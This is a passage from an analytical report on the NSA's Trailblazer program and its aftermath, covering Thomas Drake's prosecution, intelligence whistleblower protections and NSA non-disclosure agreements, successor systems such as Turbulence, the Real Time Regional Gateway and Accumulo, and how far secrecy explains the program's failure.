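When he accepted the Ridenhour Prize, Drake accused the government of "retaliation, reprisal and retribution" and said it wanted to warn others who might speak out. Several facts support him. The FBI searched the homes of the people who had signed the complaint to the inspector general. By the defense's account, three of the five retention charges concerned papers he had because of the audit. Welch also wanted to fine him because he had received an award for whistleblowing.

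The timing also suggests that the FBI more likely acted in 2007 because of the leak than because of the complaint. The searches came almost five years after the complaint but only nineteen months after the Times revealed the surveillance program. Agents found no evidence tying Drake to the Times, but they still had his contacts with Gorman and the papers from his house. Investigators often pursue charges over what they find even when they were looking for something else, so the case against Drake could have gone ahead without any wish to retaliate.

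The treatment of Thomas Tamm makes this explanation less satisfying. Tamm, a former Justice Department lawyer, said publicly that he had been a source for the Times story. According to reports in April 2011, the department had suspended its investigation of him. The government thus appeared to be letting an admitted source of the surveillance leak go free while it prepared to try Drake over his dealings with the Sun. Drake may have been the easier target because the government had documents from his house.

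Drake had accused the NSA of wasting more than a billion dollars. The agency's security office investigated him together with the FBI, and the agency judged which of his papers were secret and which exhibits would be too harmful to show in court. The NSA's role was a problem even if its officials acted entirely in good faith. Only a judge and a few cleared lawyers and experts checked the agency's judgments, and they worked mostly from sealed filings.

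### What the law protected then

Drake had very little legal protection because Congress had excluded NSA employees from the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. The act shields most federal employees who report waste or lawbreaking, and it can cover unclassified information given to a reporter. A Department of Agriculture employee who told the Sun about a wasteful computer project there would have had a good chance of protection from dismissal.

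In 1998, Congress passed a separate law for intelligence staff, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act. It lets them report an "urgent concern," such as a serious abuse or a violation of law involving classified activities, to the congressional intelligence committees. The employee first goes to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. If the inspector general finds it credible, the head of the agency must send it to the committees within seven days. If the inspector general rejects it, the employee can go to the committees directly, but must first tell the inspector general and follow the agency's instructions for protecting secrets.

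Despite its name, the 1998 act protected the complaint itself but did not forbid retaliation against the person who made it. It also excluded differences of opinion about public policy, and an unsympathetic reader could have classed the choice between Trailblazer and ThinThread as one. The act was written for current employees and contractors, so it did little for the four people who complained in 2002.

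Congress tried to strengthen the general whistleblower law in 2010. Early versions of the bill covered intelligence employees, but House Republicans removed those provisions after WikiLeaks began publishing classified documents. One senator then anonymously blocked the rest of the bill.

### What has changed since

In October 2012 President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 19, which for the first time barred intelligence agencies from punishing employees who report wrongdoing through approved channels. It covers dismissal, demotion and the loss of a security clearance, which ends an intelligence career as surely as dismissal does. An employee dissatisfied with the agency's answer can ask for a review by three outside inspectors general, who can recommend a remedy but cannot order one.

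Congress wrote the main protections into law in 2014 and extended them to contractors in 2018. At the end of 2019, it also wrote the outside review panel into law. These laws are harder for a later president to remove than a directive, but they do not let NSA employees sue over retaliation.

An early case showed how much depends on the agency's willingness to act. In 2016 an outside review board recommended firing George Ellard, the NSA's inspector general, over claims that he had retaliated against a whistleblower. His office was one of the main places NSA employees could take a complaint. The Pentagon declined to fire him, according to his lawyer, cited in The News International's *Intelligence watchdog NSA says will encourage whistleblowers to come forward*. It may have had good reasons for disagreeing with the board.

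The new rules would have only partly helped Drake. They protect what he told the auditors and Congress, and today he could ask the panel to review the suspension of his clearance. The NSA would answer that it suspended the clearance because of the documents in his house, and the panel would have to decide whether that was the real reason. The rules still would not protect his conversations with Gorman, and they do not prevent the FBI from searching a whistleblower's home if a judge approves the warrant.

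### The allegations of John Crane

Employees also need to trust an inspector general to keep their names secret. John Crane, a former assistant inspector general at the Defense Department, alleged in 2016 that after the Times story appeared, senior colleagues gave the Justice Department the identities of people who had helped with the Trailblazer complaint. He also alleged that the inspector general's office had improperly destroyed records that Drake's defense lawyers wanted and had then misled the judge about it.

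If Crane is right about the names, the complainants became suspects partly because they used the channel the government told them to use. The pattern of the searches is consistent with his account but does not prove it. Roark and the three builders were well-known opponents of Hayden's decisions, so investigators could have identified them without the inspector general's help. Crane had inside knowledge from working in the office, but he also had a possible grievance, having left in 2013 after a dispute with his superiors.

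His allegation about the destroyed records is in some ways more serious, because Drake's lawyers needed the audit papers to explain three of the five documents. The Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency that handles whistleblower complaints, referred the allegation for investigation.

### The non-disclosure agreements in 2026

To make sure employees know about these protections, Congress requires every federal non-disclosure agreement to state that it does not override their right to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. Agencies may not spend money to enforce an agreement that lacks this statement. The whistleblower law itself does not cover the NSA, but Congress has also put the requirement into almost every annual spending law since 1988, and those spending laws do cover the agency.

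In August 2026, the NSA's inspector general reported in *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* that the agency was not complying with the requirement to include whistleblower protections in these agreements. Investigators searched the agency's files and found five agreements that the NSA had written itself. Four, including forms for people who supervise tests and for members of the NSA's advisory board, did not mention whistleblower protections. The fifth, the Security Agreement that every new employee signs, mentioned them but lacked the current required text. Drake signed a Security Agreement when he joined in 2001, and the grand jury later cited it against him.

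The investigators found five more documents that implied a duty of secrecy but were not called non-disclosure agreements, and none of them had the required text either. The text was also missing from the template for the electronic forms that employees must accept before they can see especially restricted programs. Those employees are the most likely to learn of a secret abuse and have the fewest colleagues they can discuss it with.

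No office at the NSA was responsible for the agency's agreements, so nobody could give the inspector general a complete list, and there may be others. After an inquiry from Senator Charles Grassley, the inspector general's whistleblower coordinator had already warned the agency that it might be breaking the law, then checked again and found that it had not made the necessary changes.

The practical harm is probably smaller than these findings suggest. New employees also sign two government-wide agreements that contain the full text, and take training on whistleblowing every year. Anyone who reads all of this material will learn about the right to complain, but an employee who looks only at the most recent form, on the day of joining a restricted program, may conclude that it allows no exceptions. NSA managers accepted all three recommendations, which were to create a process for checking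 the agreements, name someone responsible and correct the existing forms.

The findings came while the administration was considering a much wider use of non-disclosure agreements. By June 2026 the Office of Personnel Management had received more than 30,000 comments on a plan to make federal workers sign them (Wagner, 2026, *Lawmakers, unions and civil society groups urge withdrawal of governmentwide NDA plan*). Critics said the plan would violate the First Amendment and discourage whistleblowers. In September Democrats from Virginia introduced a bill that would let federal whistleblowers sue if an agency disciplined them for breaking a non-disclosure agreement (Wagner, 2026, *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*).

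## Later NSA systems: Turbulence, the Real Time Regional Gateway and Accumulo

The NSA built several other systems that each did part of Trailblazer's job. Turbulence directly replaced Trailblazer. The Real Time Regional Gateway gave analysts and troops in Iraq, and later elsewhere, quick access to intercepted calls and other data. Accumulo is a database that the agency's engineers wrote for their own use and then gave away.

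Much of what the public knows about Turbulence and the Gateway comes from Edward Snowden, a systems administrator at an NSA center in Hawaii who gave journalists a large collection of the agency's files in 2013. News organizations have published 813 of these documents, along with 2,142 issues of SIDtoday, an internal NSA newsletter, according to Electrospaces' *The Libroot collective launched a new archive containing all the Snowden files* (2026). NSA employees often wrote this material to explain or promote their projects to colleagues, so it is better evidence of what the agency built than of how well it worked.

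### Turbulence

Keith Alexander started Turbulence within months of becoming NSA director in August 2005. Washington Technology's *Hard sell* (2007) described it as a collection of smaller programs with goals similar to Trailblazer's. If one piece failed, the NSA could drop it and keep the rest. Turbulence also included work that Trailblazer's first plans had not emphasized, including detecting threats to computer networks and breaking into remote computers. The article named no contractor for Turbulence.

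*Unraveling NSA's TURBULENCE Programs* (Sesek, 2014), citing the Baltimore Sun, put Turbulence's cost in 2007 at nearly $500 million a year across nine programs. The Center for Public Integrity called Turbulence a $500 million program without saying whether that covered one year or the whole effort. If the annual figure is right, Turbulence cost more than twice as much per year as Trailblazer had. Its nine programs would have averaged about $55 million a year each, much less than Trailblazer but about eighteen times the $3 million that Eddington gives for ThinThread.

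Congress was unhappy with Turbulence early on. In February 2007 Gorman reported in the Baltimore Sun that, according to two former government officials, lawmakers had concluded that it was over budget, not delivering and poorly led. The officials also said the program had little or no strategy for pulling its parts together. In questions they published for a hearing on March 27, the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote that Turbulence was experiencing "the same management deficiencies" that had troubled the NSA since at least the end of the Cold War.

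The committee's staff also asked whether the NSA should put all of the program's money into a single budget. Some lawmakers doubted that anyone had fully examined its problems while the money was in several places. This is a disadvantage of small projects. Congress could ask what Trailblazer cost and when it would be finished, but with nine separate programs, somebody first has to add up the costs and work out which programs depend on each other, because a delay that may look minor in one can hold up others.

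Alexander had some of the same concerns. In April he appointed Prescott Winter as the agency's first chief technology officer. Winter was a career NSA employee who had run the office that worked with private companies. Internal documents listed getting Turbulence under control among his likely priorities. He also had to deal with a shortage of electricity for the NSA's growing number of computers.

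Later that month, an internal task force told employees that the NSA lacked vision and could not set objectives and meet them. Employees did not trust one another, according to Infowarrior's *Management shortcomings seen at NSA* (2007), a news report forwarded to a mailing list. The 1999 reviewers had described much the same problems, and seven years of reorganization, including a program with cultural change as an official goal, had apparently not fixed them.

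Outside experts disagreed about how much of the trouble was the NSA's fault. Matthew Aid, a writer on national security and former NSA analyst, told Washington Technology that the agency clearly needed more changes. Jim Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, was more sympathetic because he thought the task was very large. He supported the move to smaller, faster programs and said the country no longer needed to build "big dinosaurs." Despite the criticism, Washington Technology expected Congress to give the NSA most or all of the extra $1 billion that Alexander wanted for fiscal 2008.

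People without clearances saw almost nothing of this work. Thomas Drake faced felony charges for keeping five documents, and two of them, "Regular Meetings" and "What a Success," were about Turbulence.

The leaked files give a clearer view of one component, Turmoil, which examines internet traffic as it passes over a network link. NSA's *Some Key (SSO) Cyber Milestone Dates Since Fall 2005* records how fast the agency could process such traffic. In 2006 it could handle 622 megabits a second. By March 2009 Turmoil was running at 2.5 gigabits a second, and during 2010 and 2011 the NSA deployed a 10-gigabit version around the world. The speed had risen sixteenfold in about five years, with working equipment at each step. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for ThinThread.

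These figures measure how much traffic the equipment could examine, not whether analysts learned anything useful from it. They also describe only part of the program. Sesek used leaked and declassified documents to describe five of the nine programs. The other four may have failed, or may not appear in the published files.

The 2007 criticism of Turbulence was probably fair, since it came from both Congress and officials, and the program's own director reorganized its management. But Turbulence was about eighteen months old at the time, and at least one important part of it was in worldwide use four years later. Trailblazer had produced nothing comparable after six years. However, building the system in smaller pieces did not necessarily save money.

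### The Real Time Regional Gateway

While Congress was criticizing Turbulence, the NSA was already running another system, the Real Time Regional Gateway, in Baghdad. Rick Ledgett, then the agency's deputy director, traced it to a sharp rise in casualties from roadside bombs and ambushes that began in 2005. In Fox News' *Inside the NSA's Real Time Regional Gateway*, he called the program a complete change in how the agency supported troops in the field.

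James Heath, Alexander's science adviser, led the project, which began under the name RT10. SAIC, which had failed to deliver Trailblazer, designed the prototype, and the NSA regarded the system as one of its greatest successes. SAIC may have assigned better people to the second project, but its work on the Gateway makes it harder to blame Trailblazer's failure mainly on the choice of contractor.

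Heath (2007) told NSA employees in *RT10* that the agency collected a great deal of data in Iraq, but troops who wanted it had to search databases in the United States. Sending the data there and loading it could take several hours. The connections were also too slow to carry everything, so equipment in Iraq filtered out a large share of the data before anyone analyzed it. Heath's team put storage and analysis software in Baghdad instead, where both troops and analysts elsewhere could use it.

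The "RT" in the name stood for "real time." The "10" stood for a plan to make the process ten times faster in each round of development, which the team called a spin. Heath thought a full system could cut the time between intercepting a message and having usable intelligence from 1,000 minutes (almost 17 hours) to one minute, which would take three tenfold improvements.

The spins were short. In slides released in 2015, the NSA dated the second to November 2006 and the third to January 2007. Trailblazer's first operating version, by contrast, was due nine years after the program started. The second spin included improvements that analysts had identified, and the third included changes they had asked for. NSA's *RT10 Overview*, another copy of the slides, adds that developers were available to respond to analysts' needs.

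The team's job was also much narrower than Trailblazer's, at least at first. It had to cover one city, for users who could say within days whether the system was helping. Heath wanted each gateway in Baghdad to handle 100 million phone call records, 1 million recorded conversations and 100 million internet traffic records a day. The city had 4 to 5 million residents, so this allowed for 20 to 25 phone records per person a day.

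Storing so many phone records was not especially difficult. If each took 100 bytes, a day's records would fill about 10 gigabytes, and an ordinary disk of the time could hold several weeks of them. The recordings needed far more space. Even so, falling storage costs had made it practical, for one city, to keep data the NSA would earlier have thrown away.

Heath wanted the Gateway to keep data that had no link to a known target, because software might later find a new target in it. ThinThread did nearly the opposite, discarding most traffic as it went past. There is no documented link between the two systems. The NSA was already using ThinThread's contact-mapping component in Mainway, so an indirect influence is possible, but both systems could equally have drawn on methods that were common by then.

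The NSA opened a gateway in Afghanistan in July 2008, almost a year later than Heath had predicted. The Intercept's *Mission Creep* (2019) describes how Norway, Denmark and other allies supplied it with phone metadata their forces had collected. In return, they received warnings of attacks and better information about targets. By January 2013, fourteen countries were taking part.

By 2012 there were eleven gateways, two of them on submarines. One, in San Antonio, Texas, had been used against drug cartels and people smugglers on the Mexican border since 2010. In 2012 it began receiving metadata from the main US internet lines. The NSA reported that the system had helped capture two members of a cartel's "hit squad" by August 2010. At that time, only 13 of the 28 people in one of the Texas offices using it had formal training.

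The NSA has not published the Gateway's total cost. At a meeting in February 2008, the Drug Enforcement Administration asked for up to $10 million to install a Gateway at its intelligence center in El Paso. That figure probably excludes most of the development work, which the NSA had already paid for, but it suggests that an agency could add a site for a small fraction of Trailblazer's annual cost.

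### How good the evidence of its effect is

According to an NSA presentation about Afghanistan, the Gateway played a key role in 90 percent of the operations that grew out of signals intelligence in 2011. These amounted to 2,270 capture-or-kill operations, with 6,534 "enemies killed in action" and 1,117 people detained.

The Intercept also reported that the system contributed to more than 70 percent of all combat operations that year. This looks like the product of two NSA figures, 90 percent and an official's 2009 statement that signals intelligence drove or contributed to over 80 percent of combat operations, which multiply to 72 percent. If so, it is only a rough estimate, because the two figures cover different years and slightly different kinds of operation.

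These numbers show that troops used the Gateway heavily, but not how the operations would have gone without it. The presentation did not define "enemy" or say how often an operation killed or captured the wrong person. Other leaked documents on US drone strikes described a practice of counting men of military age as enemies killed in action unless information showed otherwise. If officials used the same practice here, some mistakes would have gone into the total as successes.

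Claims about Iraq have a similar problem. Shane Harris argued in his book *@War* that the NSA's work was perhaps the most important reason the 2007 surge in US troops succeeded. In a passage quoted in emptywheel's *If the NSA “Won” the War in Iraq* (2014), he reported that General David Petraeus, who commanded the coalition forces, credited this work with removing almost 4,000 insurgents from the battlefield. Ledgett told Fox News that one of the commanding generals had put the number at over 4,000. Both figures apparently come from the same estimate, which covered more than the Gateway, since Harris was also describing hacking and other NSA operations.

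Harris also attributed the fall in violence to more American troops in Baghdad's most dangerous neighborhoods and to some 80,000 Sunni fighters joining the campaign against al-Qaeda in Iraq. All of this happened at about the same time, so it is very hard to isolate the effect of one computer system.

A story in SIDtoday's *Hollywood Special Effects?* (2009) illustrates the difficulty. An NSA employee was demonstrating the Gateway in Baghdad when an FBI analyst asked whether it was why rockets had stopped falling on the Green Zone, the fortified area that held the US embassy. The employee nodded and smiled. The system may well have helped, but the employee was there to show it off and was not a neutral source.

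General Daniel Bolger, who served in the war, wrote in 2014 that the surge had won nothing and only bought time, because the insurgents had since returned as the Islamic State. Emptywheel used his argument to question the NSA's claims and added that such techniques lose value as targets learn to avoid them. But Bolger's argument is about the outcome of the war, and the Gateway could have found thousands of insurgents and saved many soldiers' lives even if the wider strategy failed.

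There is less evidence about civilian deaths. Ledgett said that the program reduced accidental killings because analysts could draw on several sources, but he gave no figures. Kristian Berg Harpviken, an Afghanistan specialist at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, disagreed. He told Norwegian public television that faster intelligence had led to more raids and left less time to check the information, and that many civilians had died as a result.

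In 2010 US special forces attacked the convoy of an Afghan parliamentary candidate and killed several people. They had tracked a SIM card that they believed belonged to a senior Taliban leader. Kate Clark, who investigated the attack for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, found that its owner was a relative helping with the campaign. People who knew local politics could have told the soldiers who he was. The Intercept did not report that the Gateway had supplied the information, but the case shows how a system can locate a phone correctly while its users are wrong about the owner.

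Troops could judge the Gateway's speed for themselves. A convoy that received a warning would often learn the same day whether there had been an ambush. Mistaken identity was much harder to notice, especially if nobody investigated after a raid, so the developers probably got better feedback about delays than about errors that killed the wrong people.

Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, noted that officials always base claims of the Gateway's effectiveness on classified evidence. She compared these claims with the 2013 claim that collecting Americans' phone records in bulk was a valuable tool against terrorism, which she said failed under rigorous examination. The comparison is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that the claims about the Gateway are false. Soldiers outside the NSA praised it, and many of them depended on it.

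Critics have made mistakes with secret evidence too. In November 2013 the Norwegian newspaper Dagbladet used a leaked chart to report that the United States had spied on 33 million calls in Norway. The head of Norway's intelligence service replied that his own people had collected the data abroad and shared it with the NSA. Journalists in other countries had misread similar charts. Six years later The Intercept, two of whose founders were involved in the original reporting, reviewed the documents and concluded that the Norwegian service was right.

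### Accumulo and its labels

As the Gateway spread, its managers had to decide who could see which data. At the El Paso meeting, officials pointed out that many law enforcement officers lacked the necessary clearances. The proposed solution was to have the software show each person only the data they had permission to see. NSA staff were already working on this problem in Iraq and Afghanistan.

Another NSA team was then looking for a database with that ability. According to the Database of Databases, an online catalog, the team's computer scientists and mathematicians began comparing existing technologies in January 2008 to find a way to store huge amounts of data with different levels of sensitivity. In July they decided to write their own version of Bigtable, a system Google had described in a 2006 paper.

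Bigtable spreads a very large table over many ordinary computers, and engineers can add more as the table grows. It stores each cell separately, under a key made up of the row, the column and a timestamp. Google had already shown that the design worked for its own services, so the NSA team could concentrate on adding a way to control access to each cell.

In Accumulo, every cell can carry a label that states who may read it. Suppose that a database holds this record of a phone call between C, who lives abroad, and E, an American in Ohio:

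| Row | Column | Value | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call 8841 | Time and length | 2:05 p.m., 6 minutes | partner or NSA |
| Call 8841 | Caller | C's number | NSA |
| Call 8841 | Person called | E's number | NSA and court order |

An officer from an allied country, who has the "partner" permission, searches for call 8841 and gets only the first line. An NSA analyst who runs the same search gets the first two. A second analyst, who also has permission under a court order, gets all three. The database checks the labels before it sends any results, so nobody has to black out E's number by hand.

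Without labels on cells, the NSA could have restricted the whole record to the second analyst, hiding harmless information from everyone else. Or it could have kept a separate database for each of the three groups and tried to keep them consistent. Adam Fuchs, one of Accumulo's developers, said in 2013 that every application the NSA built had to deal with several levels of access in some way, according to a news report reposted by Korean Entertainment Blog (2013). Building the checks into the database saved each team from writing them again.

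The labels work only if someone labels each cell correctly and the system can identify the user. They also cannot stop people from copying data they have permission to see. Electrospaces noted that Snowden said he got nearly all the documents he gave to journalists through Heartbeat, an internal document-sharing program he had written with his boss's approval. Accumulo also could not have solved Trailblazer's problem with data formats by itself, since it stores data in whatever format each program uses.

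### The release and the Senate's objection

The NSA gave Accumulo's source code to the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, use and change. Apache accepted Accumulo into its program for new projects on September 12, 2011, released a version in December, and made it a full project on March 21, 2012. Outsiders could now follow discussions on a public mailing list and report faults in the code, but they still could not see the NSA's data or what the agency did with it.

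Three months later, the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to restrict the Pentagon's use of Accumulo. Technology Job Is No Excuse's *The Accumulo Challenge, Part I* (2012) quoted section 929 of the committee's version of the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2013. The section barred every part of the Defense Department from using Accumulo after September 30, 2013, unless the department's chief information officer certified that the software met one of two conditions.

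One condition was that no viable open-source database with broad industry support offered comparable security features that the officer considered essential. The committee named HBase and Cassandra, two other Apache databases, as examples of possible alternatives. The other condition, according to Route Fifty's *Is NSA's Accumulo open source or Google knock-off?* (2012), was that Accumulo itself be distinctive and successful in industry. The bill also required the NSA to help the developers of HBase, Cassandra and similar databases add Accumulo's security features.

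The committee's concern was reasonable, because a government database can compete unfairly with commercial products and the Pentagon could end up maintaining software that nobody else uses. If HBase could do the same job with labels added, the NSA's engineers might have done better to improve it instead of building their own database.

But section 929 put the burden of proof on software that already existed and was free to anyone. Techdirt's *Senate Not Concerned About How Often NSA Spies On Americans* argued that the Senate should encourage such a secretive agency to release its work, which the agency rarely did. The instruction to help HBase and Cassandra also weakened the case against Accumulo, since it implied that those databases still lacked the features the NSA needed. Because Accumulo's code was public, companies could build products on it instead of competing with it.

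The project continued after the dispute, and a new version appeared in May 2013. By then Fuchs had left the NSA. Webster (2013), in *From NSA to open source*, identified him as the chief technology officer of Sqrrl, a startup that grew out of Accumulo.

Accumulo's open-source release drew a different kind of objection in June 2013, just after the first Snowden stories. In *Should the Apache Foundation delist Accumulo?*, Slee (2013) asked whether a public software foundation should host a tool so important to NSA surveillance. He quoted a technology journalist who had called it the "technological linchpin" of the agency's data analysis. Apache continued to host the project.

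Other companies adopted Accumulo, though it never became as popular as the databases the Senate had named. Cloudera offers a packaged version, which its *OpDB powered by Apache Accumulo overview* recommends mainly to government agencies. In 2018 one ranking placed Accumulo third among databases of its type, behind Cassandra and HBase, and 67th among databases of all kinds. Most businesses do not need a separate access rule for every cell, so the feature that made Accumulo valuable to the NSA gave them little reason to choose it.

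## How much of the failure secrecy explains

Secrecy may have caused Trailblazer's failure, or at least prolonged it, by shielding the program from public scrutiny that could have helped correct its errors. Nobody without a clearance could examine Trailblazer, whereas anyone could read Accumulo's code.

The first premise is mostly true. The NSA announced the main contracts, and Hayden admitted to delays in an open Senate hearing. But the public learned what reviewers had said about the program only years after the important decisions.

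The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy made a well-known case for the second premise in its March 1997 report. Congress had created the bipartisan commission, and Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan chaired it. The commissioners described secrecy as a form of government regulation whose extent and content the public cannot know. They argued that too much of it leaves policymakers poorly informed and protects officials from having to answer for their decisions. They wanted a law under which most secrets would expire after ten years unless an agency justified keeping them, but Congress never passed one. The commission was concerned with government decisions in general and did not compare secret purchases with open ones, so its report makes the premise plausible but does not show that a secret computer project is more likely to fail.

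Secrecy could have prolonged Trailblazer's failure even if it had little to do with causing it. Reviewers with clearances had found serious problems by July 2001, so the NSA could detect its errors, but it was under little pressure to correct them.

### Secret successes and open failures

Secrecy alone is not enough to ruin a computer project. ThinThread and the Real Time Regional Gateway were as secret as Trailblazer, yet ThinThread produced a working prototype for a few million dollars and the Gateway spread from Baghdad to eleven sites. Another comparison comes from the NSA's early history, when the agency tried twice within about ten years to build a machine that could handle its growing volume of data.

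In the mid-1950s listening sites were sending the agency 37 tons of intercepts a month, more than its machines could sort. The first attempt at a solution was a computer called NOMAD. According to Hogan's *General and Special-Purpose Computers* (1986), Raytheon won the contract in 1951 after an evaluation of several bids. The design needed technology that did not yet exist, senior staff on the project changed, and the work fell badly behind. The agency, though secret, ended the failing project in June 1954, after about three years and without any help from journalists. In a declassified history of its computers, the NSA puts the cost at more than $3 million, or roughly $20 million in 2000 prices.

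The NSA then set up a group to survey what large equipment it needed. Before ordering anything, it also paid IBM to study high-speed memory and the design of a complete system. The result was HARVEST, which IBM delivered in 1962. Its core was Stretch, a computer IBM was also building for the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, and IBM added special equipment for searching and comparing long streams of text.

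HARVEST resembled Trailblazer in several ways. According to the NSA, it cost more and ran more slowly than planned, and was very difficult to use. Two of the agency's leading computer experts, Howard Engstrom and Samuel Snyder, had opposed it. They thought the technology was not advanced enough and that HARVEST would take money from another project that had grown out of Engstrom's own research. The director, Lieutenant General John Samford, approved it anyway, much as Hayden later chose Trailblazer over the objections of ThinThread's builders.

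This time the director's choice worked out. The NSA used HARVEST for fourteen years, and its programmers kept finding new uses for it. According to James Bamford, it could search more than seven million decrypted messages for 7,000 keywords in under four hours. Outside criticism of the design might have made HARVEST cheaper or faster, but it was useful despite the secrecy.

Large government software projects that were not secret also failed around the time of Trailblazer. In June 2001 the FBI hired SAIC to build the Virtual Case File, software for filing and sharing case documents. The bureau kept changing its requirements and its managers, and it abandoned the project in early 2005 after spending about $170 million. The Air Force spent about $1 billion between 2004 and 2012 on the Expeditionary Combat Support System, intended to replace more than 200 older supply and maintenance systems.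 It canceled the project after getting almost nothing it could use. The main contractor, Computer Sciences Corporation, had been one of SAIC's partners on Trailblazer.

The table matches these cases against secrecy and four other possible explanations. "Weak buyer" means the agency lacked the skill to specify or manage the work. The entries are judgments, and some are based on little evidence.

| Case | Secret | Oversized or shifting job | Weak buyer | Close contractor ties | Hard problem | Result |
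|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailblazer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Abandoned after six years |
| ThinThread | Yes | No | Partly | None known | Yes | Working prototype, then dropped |
| Real Time Regional Gateway | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | Wide use |
| NOMAD | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Stopped after three years |
| HARVEST | Yes | Partly | No | Unclear | Yes | Fourteen years of use |
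| Virtual Case File | No | Yes | Yes | None known | No | Abandoned after four years |
| Expeditionary Combat Support System | No | Yes | Yes | None known | Partly | Abandoned after eight years |

Seven cases are too few to measure how much each factor contributed, especially since this report includes them partly because they are well documented. But they show that a secret project can succeed and that an open one can fail in much the same way as Trailblazer.

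### The four rivals

The explanation that fits best is that the job was too big and its requirements kept changing. All four abandoned contracts in the table were too ambitious, while ThinThread and the Gateway each began with a narrow task. Trailblazer's plan had more than 1,000 priority items and changed with each new set of leaders. HARVEST is a partial exception because it was also ambitious, but the NSA had studied its own needs and the design before committing to it.

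Weak buying and engineering skills are closely tied to this problem, since an agency that cannot judge a design is more likely to ask for everything at once. The outside experts had found this weakness at the NSA in 1999. In HARVEST's day, the agency had experts who rejected IBM's first proposal and agreed on a different design with the company, and programmers who extended the finished machine's uses. The NSA was not the only agency with this weakness. The Department of Defense Inspector General noted in the 2004 audit that Congress's auditors had already listed the department's information technology investments as a high-risk area, and the department bought many of those systems in the open.

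The evidence is weakest for the idea that managers favored a contractor they were close to. William Black moved between SAIC and the NSA, but Engstrom had made a similar move before him. Engstrom had headed the company that built ATLAS, an early codebreaking computer for the Navy, and later led the NSA's research and became its deputy director. ATLAS worked well for a decade, and SAIC's work on the Gateway also succeeded.

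Trailblazer was technically hard to build. In 2000 the NSA could not simply copy a proven way to store and search data on the scale it needed, because Google did not publish its design for Bigtable until 2006, the year the agency gave up on Trailblazer. That difficulty can explain why parts of Trailblazer arrived late or never worked, but not why the NSA tried to build all the parts together, or why the FBI failed at the much easier task of managing case files.

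Secrecy may still have made these other problems worse. Requirements can shift more easily when no outsider compares this year's plan with last year's, and an agency that can hire only people with clearances has fewer engineers to choose from. Whether secrecy did any damage depends on how it affected particular decisions.

### How classification can do harm

There is little evidence that secrecy caused a shortage of bidders. Seven teams submitted proposals for Trailblazer in 2001 and three companies competed for the trial version, which is not unusual for a large defense contract. Classification probably did more to limit the supply of people. In *Intelligence Reform*, Walker (2008), then head of the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, told a Senate subcommittee that delays and other obstacles in the Pentagon's clearance program were serious enough to make it a high-risk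 area. A contractor waiting months for clearances cannot easily bring in the best person for a difficult job. This may be one reason for the complaints that SAIC did not assign enough skilled people to Trailblazer, though nobody has shown that it was.

There were also few reviewers. The same outside team carried out both 2001 modernization studies. The Department of Defense Inspector General looked for inspector general reports from the previous five years and found one on Trailblazer and none on ThinThread.

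Secrecy did more serious harm by preventing any public test. When a company says its database is fast, customers and competitors can measure it. Supporters of ThinThread and Trailblazer each cited studies that nobody outside could repeat, and they were still arguing about the results more than fifteen years later. People with clearances could have run both systems on the same traffic, but they had no outside competitor to embarrass them into doing it.

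Some of this testing would have been possible in public. Since 1992 the National Institute of Standards and Technology has run open competitions, with Pentagon support, in which research groups search the same collections of documents and compare their results. A similar test on harmless or invented email could have shown whether a system found the important messages without revealing which real communications the NSA could intercept. The test would not have shown whether the system could keep up with the traffic on a busy cable.

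Even when reviewers reached a clear conclusion, classification limited what anyone could do with it. A member of Congress who received the 2004 audit could not quote its secret passages at a public hearing or give them to a reporter without breaking the rules. NSA managers had carried out the security review of the draft, so the agency under audit helped decide which criticisms of it were secret. Most of the audit's pages are marked to stay classified until November 23, 2029. Under the Moynihan commission's proposal, the NSA would normally have had to justify keeping them secret after December 2014.

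Two open projects suggest very different estimates of how much longer Trailblazer lasted because the criticism of it was secret. In May 2004, a panel of outside engineers published a critical review of the FBI's modernization program, and the bureau abandoned the Virtual Case File less than a year later. If the NSA had reacted as quickly to the July 2001 study, it would never have signed the SAIC contract and would have saved most of the $1.2 billion.

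But in April 2006, 23 British computer scientists publicly called for an independent review of the National Health Service's huge computer program, and the government only announced that it would dismantle the program in September 2011, more than five years later. The NSA took about as long to abandon Trailblazer after its first bad review.

Publicity might therefore have saved nearly all of the money or none of it. A reasonable guess is that it would have ended Trailblazer a year or two sooner, saving $200 million to $400 million at the program's average rate of spending. On that estimate, secrecy explains a meaningful part of the waste but very little of why the plan was bad.

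### Keeping Congress's auditors out

According to a 1994 CIA memorandum quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the Government Accountability Office kept a team permanently at the NSA and was in "nearly continuous contact" with the agency. The NSA gave the auditors its classified budget books if they had the right clearances and could store the books securely. By 2008 the office still had its space at the NSA but no longer used it. Walker told senators that he did not want his staff sitting there "twiddling their thumbs" when Congress was not sending any requests.

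Walker explained that the office had the legal right to examine the intelligence agencies' programs and records, with a few exceptions. It could sue most agencies that refused to hand over records, but not for records of activities that the president designated as foreign intelligence. Since 1988 the Justice Department had maintained that Congress intended its intelligence committees to be the only overseers of intelligence. Walker strongly disagreed, but he did not expect much to change without support from those committees, which had generally not asked for his help in many years.

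The auditors could get clearances. The main obstacle was that the executive branch did not want another overseer and the committees did not insist on one. This was a consequence of secrecy only in the loose sense that, in the open parts of government, many committees can request an audit and the results usually become public.

How much the office would have helped is also uncertain. The Pentagon's inspector general audited Trailblazer with access to classified papers, and the NSA still rejected two of the six recommendations. But Congress's auditors would have reported directly to the people who controlled the money, and had seen many other government computer projects go wrong. Even so, having a team at Fort Meade in 1994 had not kept the NSA from falling behind that decade.

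Congress tried to strengthen the office's position in 2010, and the White House threatened a veto. In a letter that May, James Jones, the national security adviser, argued for excluding the office from nearly every part of intelligence oversight, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The two sides compromised on a provision that ordered the director of national intelligence to write a directive on the office's access but did not itself guarantee that access. The administration withdrew its veto threat, the federation reported that autumn.

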